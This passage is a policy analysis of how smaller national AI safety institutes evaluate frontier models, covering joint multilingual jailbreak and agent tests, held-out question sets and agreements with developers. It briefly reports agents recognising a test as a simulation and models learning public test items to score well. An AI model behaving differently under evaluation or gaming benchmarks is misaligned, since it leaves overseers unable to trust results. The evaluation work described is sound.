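
Guidance from the other institutes is shorter and more recent. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from July 2026, sets out the minimum that anyone who tests a model should report: the purpose, the method, the model's version and settings, the limits of the result, and any conflict of interest. It recommends confidence intervals in almost every case. If a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, its true score on similar questions could plausibly be between 74% and 89%, so another model that gets 87 right may be no better. The Singaporean institute's companion piece, which the AI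 Security Institute summarises, covers testing whole AI systems, such as a customer-service agent with access to a company's files, rather than the model alone.

An institute can use the Canadian list without access to a model. By comparing the list with a developer's system card, staff can find within an hour which numbers lack an interval and which settings the company left out. They can then ask the company about these omissions.

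The main achievement in standards came from an institute's host body, ETRI, which led the work on ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an international specification for testing AI systems. It was published on 3 November 2025 after five years of drafting. The specification extends existing software testing standards with stages for checking a model and its training data, and it describes tests for bias, for inputs designed to fool the model, and for performance that gets worse in use. Work on a standard for red-teaming began in March 2025 and is due to finish in December 2027. Staff of the Japanese institute chair the committees drafting two of Japan's national AI standards. Standards that take nearly three years, or five, to draft can settle vocabulary and procedure, but they can't keep up with particular dangers when frontier developers release new models every few weeks, as they did in the autumn of 2026.

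The Canadian institute has put most of its effort into research. The government has named subjects for the 13 directed projects. Of these, benchmarks and evaluations for AI models would help most directly in testing a developer's claim, and work on the risks of autonomous agents might also help. Deepfake detection and safe robots matter for other reasons. In the separate stream where researchers choose the topics, 12 projects shared C$2.4 million in 2025, according to CIFAR's *A year of impact for AI safety in Canada* (2026). That is less than half of what the government's contribution would allow in an average year.

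ETRI, which hosts South Korea's institute, built six models that read both images and text, with safety designed into their structure, and an accompanying benchmark called HoliSafe. Of these, only the benchmark could be used to check other developers' models. Singapore's institute also studies whether people who use AI become emotionally dependent on it or stop thinking for themselves.

Most of France's record comes from work that INESIA's members did before they joined. ANSSI has teams that certify the security of digital products, and LNE has built tools for evaluating AI. Those skills are close to the ones needed to test frontier models, but INESIA's best-known contribution so far is its guidance on what evaluators should prioritise. Australia's institute is too new to have much of a record.

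### One published test of a named model

Published tests of named models by a single small institute are very rare. The relevant sources are the Japanese status report, the Canadian and Singaporean institutes' own accounts of their work, the Canadian ministry's project note, and Korean press coverage of the Korean institute. They contain one clear case, from South Korea. Singapore ran all its tests of data leaks, translated benchmarks and AI graders jointly with another institute or with the Network.

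South Korea's science ministry gave a similar count. It told Money Today that Japan, Singapore, the EU, Canada, France and Australia had published no evaluations of commercial models, and that the UK had published only two, both with the US. The ministry had an interest in making South Korea look good by comparison, and its UK figure looks too low, since the same article describes a UK report on an OpenAI model. But there is little other evidence for France and Australia.

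The only case is the South Korean institute's test of Kanana Essence 1.5, a model from Kakao, the company behind the country's main messaging app. The institute ran the test with the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), a national standards body, using evaluation tools developed in South Korea. The institute has never tested a model before release, so it presumably had much the same access as any other user. The ministry announced on 29 December 2025 that Kanana had scored higher on various safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025).

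This result favoured the developer, but the comparison was easy because Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3 were both well over a year old by then. A ranking also doesn't show whether a developer's disclosure is accurate. If Kakao had claimed that its model refuses nine dangerous requests in ten, a higher score than Llama's would neither confirm nor refute it.

Kakao later tested two newer and much smaller models, Kanana-2-1.3B and Kanana-2-3B, itself. It used AssurAI, a question set that Lim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *AssurAI*, built to uncover risks specific to Korean society and culture. The set has 11,480 items, in text, images, video and audio, across 35 categories of risk. The scores come from Open Source For You's *Kanana-2 Outscores Gemma And Qwen On AI Safety*:

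| Size class | Kakao Kanana-2 | Google Gemma | Alibaba Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3B | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 3B | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

If each score is the share of items that a model handled safely, it takes about 4,100 items per model to make chance an unlikely explanation for a gap of 0.02. AssurAI is big enough, provided Kakao ran at least that many of its items. The larger worry is that Kakao helped to write the test, because a company that knows the questions can train towards them without meaning to. Edaily lists Kakao as a joint developer of AssurAI, along with TTA and the university KAIST, in a science ministry project.

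The Korean institute could settle the matter cheaply. Kakao released both models as open source, and Gemma and Qwen are open-weight too, so anyone with a few good processors can rerun the comparison, preferably with questions Kakao has never seen. That would be a complete independent check of a developer's disclosure, but none appears to have been published.

The Korean institute has probably done a good deal of relevant work that outsiders can't judge. It ran its 42 tests between January 2025 and April 2026, or two to three a month, although it has only six technical evaluators (김, 2026, *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*). When a journalist visited in October 2026, the institute was testing the latest Korean and foreign models for cyberattack skills, national security risks and autonomous behaviour (정, 2026, *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*). That month it also presented to Japanese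 colleagues its work on attacking models with combinations of text and images (春夏冬, 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*).

But the list of the 42 models that the institute published in May 2026 gave only their names and the subjects of the tests, not the results. 이 (2026), in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*, reports a suspicion in the industry that the institute didn't want to reveal how far Korean models trail foreign ones. The science ministry, which oversees ETRI and through it the institute, also runs the national project to build Korean models. If the suspicion is right, this is the conflict of interest that the Institut Montaigne had warned about in France.

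The institute's first detailed report, on a joint test with Singapore, followed in June and used letters in place of the models' names. Kim Myung-joo, the director, has promised to publish as much as possible from now on, unless the model's developer refuses. That is an improvement, but it gives developers a veto they wouldn't otherwise have. An institute doesn't need permission to test a released model, and if it then asks permission to report the results, it voluntarily gives up some of its independence.

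### Where the work falls among the five steps

To use a disclosure, an institute has to receive it, understand it, reproduce the result, challenge it and act on it. Published work covers some of these steps more than others.

| Kind of work | Main examples | Steps it helps with | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guides | Japan's two guides, Canada's reporting list | Understanding; acting, through advice to companies | No evidence about any particular model |
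| Standards | ETRI's specification for AI testing | Understanding; reproducing, through shared procedures | Too slow to follow new dangers |
| Research | Canada's 13 projects, ETRI's HoliSafe | Understanding; reproducing, once new benchmarks are ready | Many topics far from developers' claims |
| Model tests | South Korea's 42 tests | Reproducing and challenging, for released models | Few published results |

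Nothing in the table helps an institute receive a confidential disclosure. In August 2026 South Korea, which has done the most testing of the six, still had no legal or institutional channel for taking in a model before release. An institute can build such a channel without any testing skill, and guides and benchmarks don't help it do so.

Almost everything developers disclose improves an institute's understanding, so the institute can ask them difficult questions, but it still has to take the answers largely on trust.

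### Do guides count as checking?

An obvious objection to Japan's approach is that a guide doesn't verify anything. Publishing more guides wouldn't help the institute find out whether a particular American model helps people break into power stations.

The argument for guides is that they raise the standard of testing across a whole economy. J-AISI's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) explains that Japan promotes AI safety mainly through guidelines and only secondarily through law. A good guide therefore has more influence there than it would in a country with strict rules. Few Japanese companies build frontier models, but many build products on them. A hospital's booking assistant can fail in ways that the model's developer never tested for, so the hospital itself needs to know how to test for them.

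Around ten companies, including NTT and SB Intuitions, joined a task force on improving the Japanese test tool, and more than 30 organisations take part in the institute's working groups. AISI Japan's *AIセーフティ評価環境 検討タスクフォース 検討報告書（2025年度版）* (2026) describes the aim as a balance between unsafe AI and AI so restricted that nobody wants it. The participation figures are evidence of interest, but not that any product became safer or that companies using the tool find faults they would otherwise have missed.

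If the defence succeeds, it justifies the guides as a way to make AI products safer, which is worthwhile but different from checking a developer's claims. Product testing could also help check those claims. A bank that tests its chatbot properly may discover that the underlying model's safeguards fail in Japanese, and if it tells the Japanese institute, the institute will have evidence that didn't come from the developer. This may happen in time, since the institute plans to collect and evaluate reports of AI incidents.

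The two goals also conflict. A test has to be public to help a whole economy, and Japan published its tool with the data included. But developers train models on huge amounts of public text, and a model trained on the questions can pass without being safe. The Canadian guidance therefore recommends keeping a large share of any question set secret, and suggests that impartial bodies such as the Network's institutes are well placed to do this.

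Checking developers' claims with unpublished requests is probably the best use of a small team. Suppose an institute writes 1,000 dangerous requests in Japanese, publishes 300 and keeps 700 secret. A developer announces that its new model refuses 96% of the public ones. The institute sends the other 700 through an ordinary customer account, which costs about $14 at the price assumed earlier, and the model refuses 84%. The margin of error is about three percentage points, so chance doesn't explain the gap. Either the secret requests are harder or the model has learned the public ones. The institute can rule out the first explanation by dividing the set at random beforehand.

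This test works only once with a closed model, because the 700 requests pass through the developer's servers and the developer can keep them. The institute then has to write new questions or get the developer to promise to delete its copy. With an open-weight model on the institute's own computers, the questions stay secret and the institute can use them again on the next release.

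## The case for relying on larger institutes and joint testing

An institute that has written 1,000 secret requests in Japanese can test one thing well, but it still can't check what a developer discloses about biological weapons or about agents that break into networks. South Korea's institute has six technical evaluators. If they split evenly across cyberattacks, biology and loss of human control, each subject gets two people. If three institutes of that size took one subject each and shared their results, each subject would get six. Relying on partners therefore helps even when all of them are small, and a partner as large as the UK institute can offer much more.

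*AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests that countries could divide the work by region or subject. A country that can't hire enough engineers could borrow experts or tools from others. Tools are easier to share than experts. Singapore and the UK both give away testing packages, called Moonshot and Inspect respectively. Both packages include many public benchmarks, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first guidance document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

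Developers would benefit too. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from a Washington think tank, warned that it would be inefficient, and often prohibitively expensive, for a company to prove a product safe by ten countries' separate measures. The Network has ten members. If each asked for pre-release access to the same model, the developer would have to vet ten teams and protect the model in ten places, probably within the same fortnight. It might well choose one or two institutes and turn the rest away. The others would then need a good relationship with the institutes that had access.

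Cooperation itself takes staff time, capacity and possibly money, according to CSIS. If one of South Korea's six evaluators spent half of each week on joint work, the institute would lose a twelfth of its testing capacity.

### The three joint exercises

In October and November 2024, before the Network had formally met, the US, UK and Singaporean institutes tried joint testing on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used three public benchmarks: school mathematics problems, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, and a set of questions in 14 languages. The teams knew the first two were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but they mainly wanted to find out how three institutes could run a test together.

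The three teams initially got different scores on the mathematics problems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports 89.9% for Singapore, 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US. After exchanging code and logs, the teams traced the gap to how each team's software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much text it let the model write. Singapore's score rose to 96.2% after the fix.

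The scores differed more on the reading test, though no team had made a mistake. The US scored the model at 82.7 out of 100, Singapore at 77.5 and the UK at 73.3. The US team had spent longer writing its instructions and had asked the model to reason step by step.

This may be the most useful result of the three exercises for a new institute. If a developer reports 96% and an institute working alone measures 90%, the institute could easily claim in public that the developer exaggerated, when its own test had only cut the model's answers short.

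The second exercise, published in February 2025, had two strands. Singapore and Japan led one on safeguards in different languages, and the UK led one on cyberattack skills. The language strand tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 (27B), in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full English set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model out of its safeguards). Members translated the prompts or checked machine translations, although some languages were tested with only part of the set. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, another AI model graded the answers, and people in the participating countries then graded them again.

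In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report that human graders found one model's answers acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%. They did not reveal which model was which. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15%. The models did worst on jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of them handled only about half acceptably. On privacy, though, both models did worse in English than in other languages.

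The human and automated graders disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. The rate was between 6% and 9% for Farsi, French and Korean, and 5% or less for the other four languages. Most often, the graders disagreed when the model opened with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway. For example, one user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what such a test requires and suggested talking to a lawyer. The automated grader accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning. The human grader rejected it because that much detail amounted to help.

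For the cyberattack strand, the UK institute tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, and on a private French benchmark, with 800 attempts at the first and 130,000 at the second. Japan and South Korea translated the material to see whether the model's skill changed with the language. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports lessons about method from this strand but no scores. One lesson was that agreeing on prompts beforehand saved much of the time that had been spent reconciling results in the first exercise.

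The third exercise, in July 2025, moved on to agents. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In one task, the user asks the agent to post tweets from a file, one of which contains a password. The agents worked with simulated tools, so nothing they did had real effects. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) withholds the names of the two models tested as agents, one closed and one open-weight.

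The closed model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the open one 23%. A failed task didn't always involve harm, because an agent could also fail a harmless task by refusing it or by being unable to use the tools. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in some failure of execution. With 156 tasks per language, chance alone can move a score of 46% by about eight points either way, so small differences between languages mean little. In a few runs, the agent's output suggested that it had recognized the task as a simulation. In one of these, the agent filled in an application under a fake identity and added that such simulations should be used responsibly.

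This time two AI models did the automated grading, and both did worse than the single grader in the second exercise. One model's grades differed from the human graders' on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's on 23% to 41%. The differences were largest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The automated graders were usually too lenient. For instance, they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

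The UK led the hacking strand of the third joint testing exercise and ran it with an Australian team and the EU AI Office (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). They tested two open models on Cybench and an easier set of 79 challenges, varying one setting at a time. Neither model gained much from more than a million tokens per task, and ten attempts gave hardly more certainty than five. An institute that had planned for ten attempts of up to 5 million tokens each could therefore cut its maximum bill by nine-tenths by running five attempts of up to 1 million. That saving may not carry over to newer models, which can work on a task for many hours and may keep making progress.

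None of the exercises is known to have used an unreleased model. The first two used open-weight models that anyone could download, and Seah and colleagues describe the models they used only by size and by whether the weights were open. The exercises have therefore taught institutes a good deal about reproducing a result, but haven't given them practice in receiving a confidential disclosure before a release. The results are also hard to act on, because a minister can't warn hospitals about a model identified only as "Model B".

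### Who designed and ran the tests

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published records of the three exercises to code what each member did, and is the source of the counts in the table. The researchers had found no fourth exercise by October 2026.

| Member | Exercises it led or co-led | Exercises in which it ran models | Main contributions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
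| Singapore | 3 | 3 | Moonshot, grading guides, analysis of the language strands |
| UK | 3 | 3 | Inspect, both hacking strands |
| US | 1 | 1 | The 14-language test in the first exercise |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | Translation, a separate run of the Japanese tests |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | A separate run of the Mandarin tests, agent hacking tests |
| France | 0 | 1 | Private hacking benchmark, a different grading prompt |
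| South Korea | 0 | 1 | Tests of model size and settings |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 | Agent hacking tests |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | Cantonese and Farsi translation and analysis |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | Ten new fraud tasks, Kiswahili grading and analysis |

*Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) also lists Japan as a leader of the third exercise, so the division between leaders and contributors isn't completely clear.

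Singapore's institute gets at most about £6 million a year from its host's grant, yet it helped to lead every exercise and ran models in all of them. A small institute can therefore be the partner that others rely on, without waiting for the UK or the US, at least for multilingual tests of released models.

France and South Korea used the third exercise to test their own ideas. The original grading prompt had the automated grader decide whether a task was malicious before judging the agent's behaviour. The French team wrote a version without that first step, because the testers already knew the answer, and ran the whole benchmark on a model it hosted itself. The Korean team tested one model at settings from fully predictable to fairly random and found no significant effect on safety. It then compared six open models, four of them in large and small versions of the same family. The larger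 version was usually safer, but in one family it did worse on fraud, and the team couldn't yet explain why.

Kenya graded and analysed Kiswahili answers in the second exercise, and in the third it also wrote ten tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the grading guides. Adan and colleagues conclude that Kenya gained a say in the content but not the means to run the test again. Canada, a far richer country, was in much the same position. The records can't show whether either country wanted more, and either may have had a role that nobody wrote down.

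I would not make too much of the two zeros in the Canadian row, one might say, since translation is useful work.

The prompts from the second exercise are public and anyone can download both models, so Canada or Kenya could rerun it without asking permission if they had the computers. But they missed the practice of doing the original testing. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant lead at least one category of harm, including its scoring, get direct access to the models, and keep the right to publish separately and reuse the data.

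### What a larger institute has reason to withhold

A smaller partner might want more than tools and methods. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposed a way for the two larger institutes to decide what to pass on to the Network. For any information that could be useful to others, they would ask whether it is sensitive or proprietary, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or create a national security risk. If both answers are no, they would share it. If either answer is yes, they would withhold it from the Network for now, though they might share it with a single trusted ally. They would decide less clear cases individually.

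| Default | Kind of information | What a smaller institute could do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share | Testing software, standards for evaluation and risk management, definitions of an AI incident, lessons on running an institute | Build and run its own tests |
| Decide case by case | Detailed test methods, early research, forecasts, results for released models | Reproduce or challenge a claim after release |
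| Withhold from the Network | Results before release, pre-release access, weights and other company secrets, reports of cyber incidents at developers | Check a claim or prepare for a danger before release |

Thurnherr argues that sharing also benefits the UK and the US, because it spares their companies conflicting foreign demands, earns trust, and brings more people to work on shared problems. But these benefits are greatest for the information in the first row, which a smaller institute could often replace with some effort of its own, whereas it has no substitute for the information in the last row.

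Suppose the UK institute learns, ten days before a release, that a new model can break into control software used by water companies in several countries. Canada's institute would want to know at once. But the finding comes from a company's unreleased model, and a leak would tell attackers what to try, so by default the UK institute would not share it with the Network.

There are good reasons for this silence. If the UK passed a developer's results to nine other governments, the developer might stop sharing them with the UK, and the smaller institutes would then lose their best-informed partner. The UK could still send a bare warning, such as advice to update the software by a certain date. That might protect the water supply, and in an emergency it could be more useful than any test. But Canada would have to act on trust, unable to understand or check the finding.

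Thurnherr's framework is one researcher's proposal, and the two larger institutes may share more in private than it recommends. The joint exercises are consistent with it, since members pooled tools and tested released models, but they may also have used open-weight models because these are easier to work with. The Canadian AI Safety Institute goes somewhat further than Thurnherr, who would decide case by case whether to share detailed methods. It suggests that evaluators could send details of successful jailbreaks securely to government bodies such as the Network's members. No public rules for such transfers seem to exist.

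A smaller institute also has to consider how much information its partner will have available to share. The framework assumes that the UK and the US know more than other countries, but Thurnherr notes that this advantage may not last. The US centre has stopped publishing reports, and the Canadian press has covered its troubles, as in NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026). The UK's access to new models also came into dispute in 2026.

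### Two countries at a time

Thurnherr's exception for trusted allies makes two-country arrangements a more promising way to share secret information than the Network. By October 2024, the UK had a partnership with Canada, whose institute was still only planned. *AI Safety Institutes* compares this partnership to the agreement between the UK and the US, which covers shared tests, staff exchanges, and information about risks and capabilities. The Canadian partnership also covers shared computing power.

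Borrowing computing power from the UK could matter a great deal to Canada. An institute with a few million Canadian dollars a year for projects can't buy many processors, while the UK institute has priority access to a huge public supply. With enough computing power, Canadian researchers could run the largest open-weight models themselves and study them in depth. There doesn't appear to be any public record of how much computing power they have received, or of the UK sharing a pre-release finding with Canada. The UK could also withdraw access to its computers.

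Japan and South Korea have begun a looser collaboration. Thirty researchers and engineers from their two institutes met on 8 and 9 October 2026 for a first joint technical workshop, as 春夏冬 reported. On the first day, the Korean side presented its policy research and model evaluations, and the Japanese side presented its trials in health care and robotics. The second day covered testing across languages and cultures, and security. Japan also described JAI-Trust, a project to build Japanese safety benchmarks, which has eight working groups on subjects including bias, jailbreaks, leaks and agents.

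The institutes said they wanted a basis for continued exchange of information, but they announced no signed agreement or plan for joint work. The pairing still makes sense, because the two have similar problems and neither depends on the other's permission. Automated and human graders disagreed most on Japanese in the second exercise, and defences against jailbreaks were among the weakest in Korean.

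Japan's institute also has test results to bring to such meetings. It measured how well models write attack code, and gave average scores out of 16 of 2.80 to the open-weight GLM-5.2 and 5.22 to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Together with South Korea's test of Kakao's model, that makes two published cases.

### The same blind spots

Thurnherr also warns of a research "monoculture", in which institutes avoid duplicating one another's work so thoroughly that nobody catches a shared mistake. This could have happened with the lock of hair. If all ten members had used the same automated grader and no human graders, they would all have accepted that answer. Their matching reports would have looked like strong confirmation, even though they all relied on the same grader's judgment.

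Such mistakes may not be spread evenly across languages. Adan and colleagues point out that the automated graders in the third exercise did worst on languages whose speakers had little control over the test. Kenya didn't run the Kiswahili tests, and India, where most speakers of Telugu and Hindi live, isn't a member. The people best placed to notice the errors had the least power to change the graders, though this doesn't prove that the division of work caused the errors.

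The members have answered this worry partly by changing their methods. After the second exercise, Vij and colleagues recommended trying different grading models, wordings and prompt languages. In the third, the members used two automated graders and kept their verdicts off the main sheets that the human graders filled in. France's alternative prompt was a similar check.

The Network's guidance takes the same position. It recommends that evaluators use the same scoring when comparing models, but vary the prompts if needed when measuring a model's best performance. It also recommends varied test questions and human checks on a sample of the automated grades, and warns that automation can lead evaluators to favour whatever is easy to score by machine. The Canadian institute adds that rigid standards can encourage developers to game the tests. These are sensible answers, but they work only if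 members spend scarce staff time repeating one another's work, which a division of labour is supposed to prevent.

The members' consensus is still narrow. In February 2026 the Network published a list of key practices and open questions, which appeared as UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The American version, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, makes clear that the consensus concerns automated evaluations.

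The guidance that followed in July 2026 covers automated tests already written by others. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, studies of how much a model helps a human attacker, and the interpretation of results. A small institute checking a developer's claim about cyberattacks would need most of these. The AI Security Institute says the Network plans to work on agents next. The guidance also leaves open whether running a test with less computing power counts as good practice, and that may be the only version many smaller institutes can afford.

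## The case for working through agreements with developers

Anything a larger partner could pass on about an unreleased model originally comes from the developer, which has the model, the full records of its tests and the engineers who can explain them. A small institute with its own agreement can question those engineers directly, without waiting for the British or American institute to decide what to share.

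The trial records can matter as much as the model. In the invented cyberattack trial, which had 30 people in each group, nearly as many volunteers broke in without the model as with it. Suppose the logs show that 12 people with the model got past the first line of defence, and only four without it. A gap that wide would rarely arise by chance, so the model probably does help beginners, even if few of them manage to break in. An institute that read only the summary would not learn this, and a partner could tell it only if the developer had given that partner the logs. One of the developer's engineers could also quickly explain whether the safeguards were switched on.

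Agreements can be quick to reach. On 26 May 2026, OpenAI promised to consider a recent request from South Korea's science ministry to cooperate with the Korean institute, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Becomes Third Country Globally to Join OpenAI GTAC*. The two sides signed an agreement about three weeks later. Japan, by comparison, has given itself a year to double its institute's staff.

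Developers also have reasons to want outside testers. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that when the company trains a new model, "nobody really knows what exactly the capabilities are" (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic signs MOU with Singapore on AI safety*). Anthropic is voluntarily giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to that of its own employees. A national institute might reasonably ask for the same access.

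### What the agreements contain

Most of these agreements are memoranda of understanding (MOUs), which record what two sides intend to do and usually aren't legally binding. The published terms mostly cover discussions between the two sides.

The Japan AI Safety Institute signed memorandums of cooperation with Anthropic on 29 October 2025 and with OpenAI on 29 May 2026. Its *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025) summarises the first as an exchange of information and best practices on how companies evaluate the abilities, limits and risks of their models. Its *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026) summarises the second as exploring cooperation on evaluation, benchmarks and cybersecurity, and exchanging views on safety in particular industries. Neither summary mentions access to a model.

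Anthropic has described its relationship with Japan in stronger terms. When it announced the Australian agreement, it listed Japan with the US and the UK as countries where "early access and technical information sharing" had helped governments form an independent view (Anthropic, 2026). Perhaps the full Japanese agreement contains more than its summary, or Anthropic gave Japan access outside the agreement. The claim may also be true mainly of the US and the UK. In 2026, Japan was still paying for a study of how to test frontier models before release, which suggests that it had done little such testing.

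South Korea has agreements with three of the leading developers. The science ministry signed the first, with Google DeepMind, in April 2026 (Google DeepMind, *Announcing our partnership with the Republic of Korea*, 2026). The Korean news site DigitalToday reported that the two sides plan joint research on safeguards and will discuss testing methods with the Korean institute.

The institute itself signed the OpenAI agreement in June. According to DigitalToday, the institute and OpenAI will share what they know about evaluation in high-risk fields and exchange technical information for a set of tests suited to Korean language and society. It was OpenAI's fourth agreement with a national institute, after those with the US, the UK and Japan. IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026) reports that a later working-level meeting was to settle the details.

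Anthropic's agreement with the science ministry, signed in the same week, comes closest to testing. Kim Myung-joo, the institute's director, and a director from South Korea's internet security agency attended a meeting in May that preceded it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *MSIT and Anthropic Discuss 'Mythos' Issues*. The partners plan to assess how safe Anthropic's models are in Korean and how people might misuse them. They also plan to red-team autonomous agents, and Anthropic agreed to cooperate with the institute on evaluating models and agents, according to DigitalToday. But two months later South Korea still had no channel for receiving models before their release. When a journalist visited in October, the institute was testing new foreign models, though it's unclear whether any of that work came from these agreements.

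In South Korea, the clearest promise of access to OpenAI's models went to the internet security agency, KISA, rather than to the AI safety institute. Governments that join GTAC, OpenAI's consultative group on cybersecurity, can use the company's latest high-performance models, and DigitalToday reported that KISA handles the work for South Korea. KISA will presumably use the models to find and fix weaknesses in Korean systems, which is useful but doesn't check what OpenAI discloses about the models. The ministry might be able to arrange for the institute to share KISA's access, if OpenAI's terms allow it.

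In Singapore, the institute signed neither of the two main agreements. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which helps to fund the institute's host, signed with Microsoft on 12 June 2026. *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that the two will develop ways to test models, including how safely they work in different languages, and will "explore" access to frontier models for testing. IMDA acknowledged that Microsoft isn't a leading frontier developer the way Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are. Microsoft has its own models and offers OpenAI's and Anthropic's through its cloud service, but it probably couldn't give Singapore access to an unreleased model from either company without that company's consent.

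Singapore's digital ministry signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic on 14 October 2026. *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026) describes planned technical exchanges with the country's safety institutions on model evaluation, testing standards and incident response. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic said at the press conference that Singapore doesn't get priority access to unreleased models, so the agreement doesn't change the Singaporean institute's access before release. Koh reported that any organisation in Singapore can apply to Anthropic's verification programme for cybersecurity work.

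Australia's agreement is the best documented, because the government published the full text and later released some of the paperwork behind it. The memorandum of 1 April 2026 between the Australian Government (2026) and Anthropic has nine clauses on areas of cooperation. Only one mentions the Australian institute, and it provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" that promote a shared understanding of AI's capabilities and risks. There is nothing about access to models, confidentiality or publication, and the two sides state that the document isn't intended to have legal effect.

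Anthropic announced more than this, promising to share its findings on the abilities and risks of new models and to take part in joint safety and security evaluations. This public promise is worth something because breaking it would make Anthropic look bad, but the Australian institute can't point to a clause that entitles it to an evaluation.

More precise terms may exist. A briefing for ministers, *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026), describes the memorandum as a "head agreement" under which departments might negotiate detailed arrangements on subjects such as safety. The department also has an "Engagement Architecture" for the agreement, but withheld the entire document in response to a freedom of information request (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026).

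The released papers include the agenda for a one-hour technical safety meeting with Anthropic. It sets aside 15 minutes for model safety, red-teaming and evaluation methods, 15 for government engagement and reporting crises that threaten public safety, and 15 for a subject the department blacked out. A meeting like this could help an institute understand a disclosure, especially if the institute was still hiring its head of testing a few months earlier, but an hour is too short to reproduce a result.

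Canada's arrangement is with Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models for businesses. In June 2025 Cohere announced that it would collaborate on research with the Canadian institute, according to BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments*. Two federal ministers then signed a memorandum with the company, which the Government of Canada announced that August in *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025). The memorandum isn't binding and mainly concerns the use of Cohere's tools in the public service, according to BetaKit's *Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses*. Even generous access to Cohere's models wouldn't help Canada check what Anthropic or OpenAI disclose about theirs.

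The table lists the known terms. It does not show whether Anthropic or Google has an agreement with France, or whether Google has one with Japan or Australia.

| Developer | Signatory and date | Pre-release access promised? | Level of access | Confidentiality and publication terms | Test known to have followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Japanese institute, October 2025 | Not in the published summary | Unknown | Unknown | Possibly the attack-code test of Claude Opus 4.8 |
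| OpenAI | Japanese institute, May 2026 | Not in the published summary | Unknown | Unknown | None known |
| Google DeepMind | South Korean science ministry, April 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None known |
| OpenAI | South Korean institute, June 2026 | Not in the announced terms | Unknown | Unknown | None known |
| Anthropic | South Korean science ministry, June 2026 | Not in the announced terms | Unknown, though the plans include red-teaming of agents | Unknown | None known |
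| Microsoft | Singapore's IMDA, June 2026 | No, only to be explored | Unknown | Unknown | None known |
| Anthropic | Singapore's digital ministry, October 2026 | No priority access, according to Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown | None known |
| Anthropic | Australian industry department, April 2026 | No | None in the signed text | None in the signed text; working plan withheld | None known |
| Cohere | Canadian government, August 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None known |

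The one possible test is weak support for working through agreements, because the Japanese institute could have run it through an ordinary customer account. The institute tested an open-weight Chinese model in the same way without needing anyone's agreement.

This secrecy makes the agreements hard to judge, because outsiders can't easily distinguish excellent confidential work from a single meeting to exchange slides. Several of the agreements are also only a few months old. The case for them therefore relies on what they could become and on the experience of the UK institute, which had far more to offer developers in return than smaller institutes do.

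### What reaches an institute by law

Smaller institutes have little legal right to obtain information or model access from developers. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and places safety duties on the developers of the very largest models, but those developers report to the science ministry. The Act hadn't given the country's AI safety institute a right to test unreleased models, since there was still no legal channel for this in August. In the European Union, developers owe their documentation to the Commission's AI Office, which can also request access to frontier models. The French institute, INESIA, has no such right and would depend on the AI Office to pass anything on.

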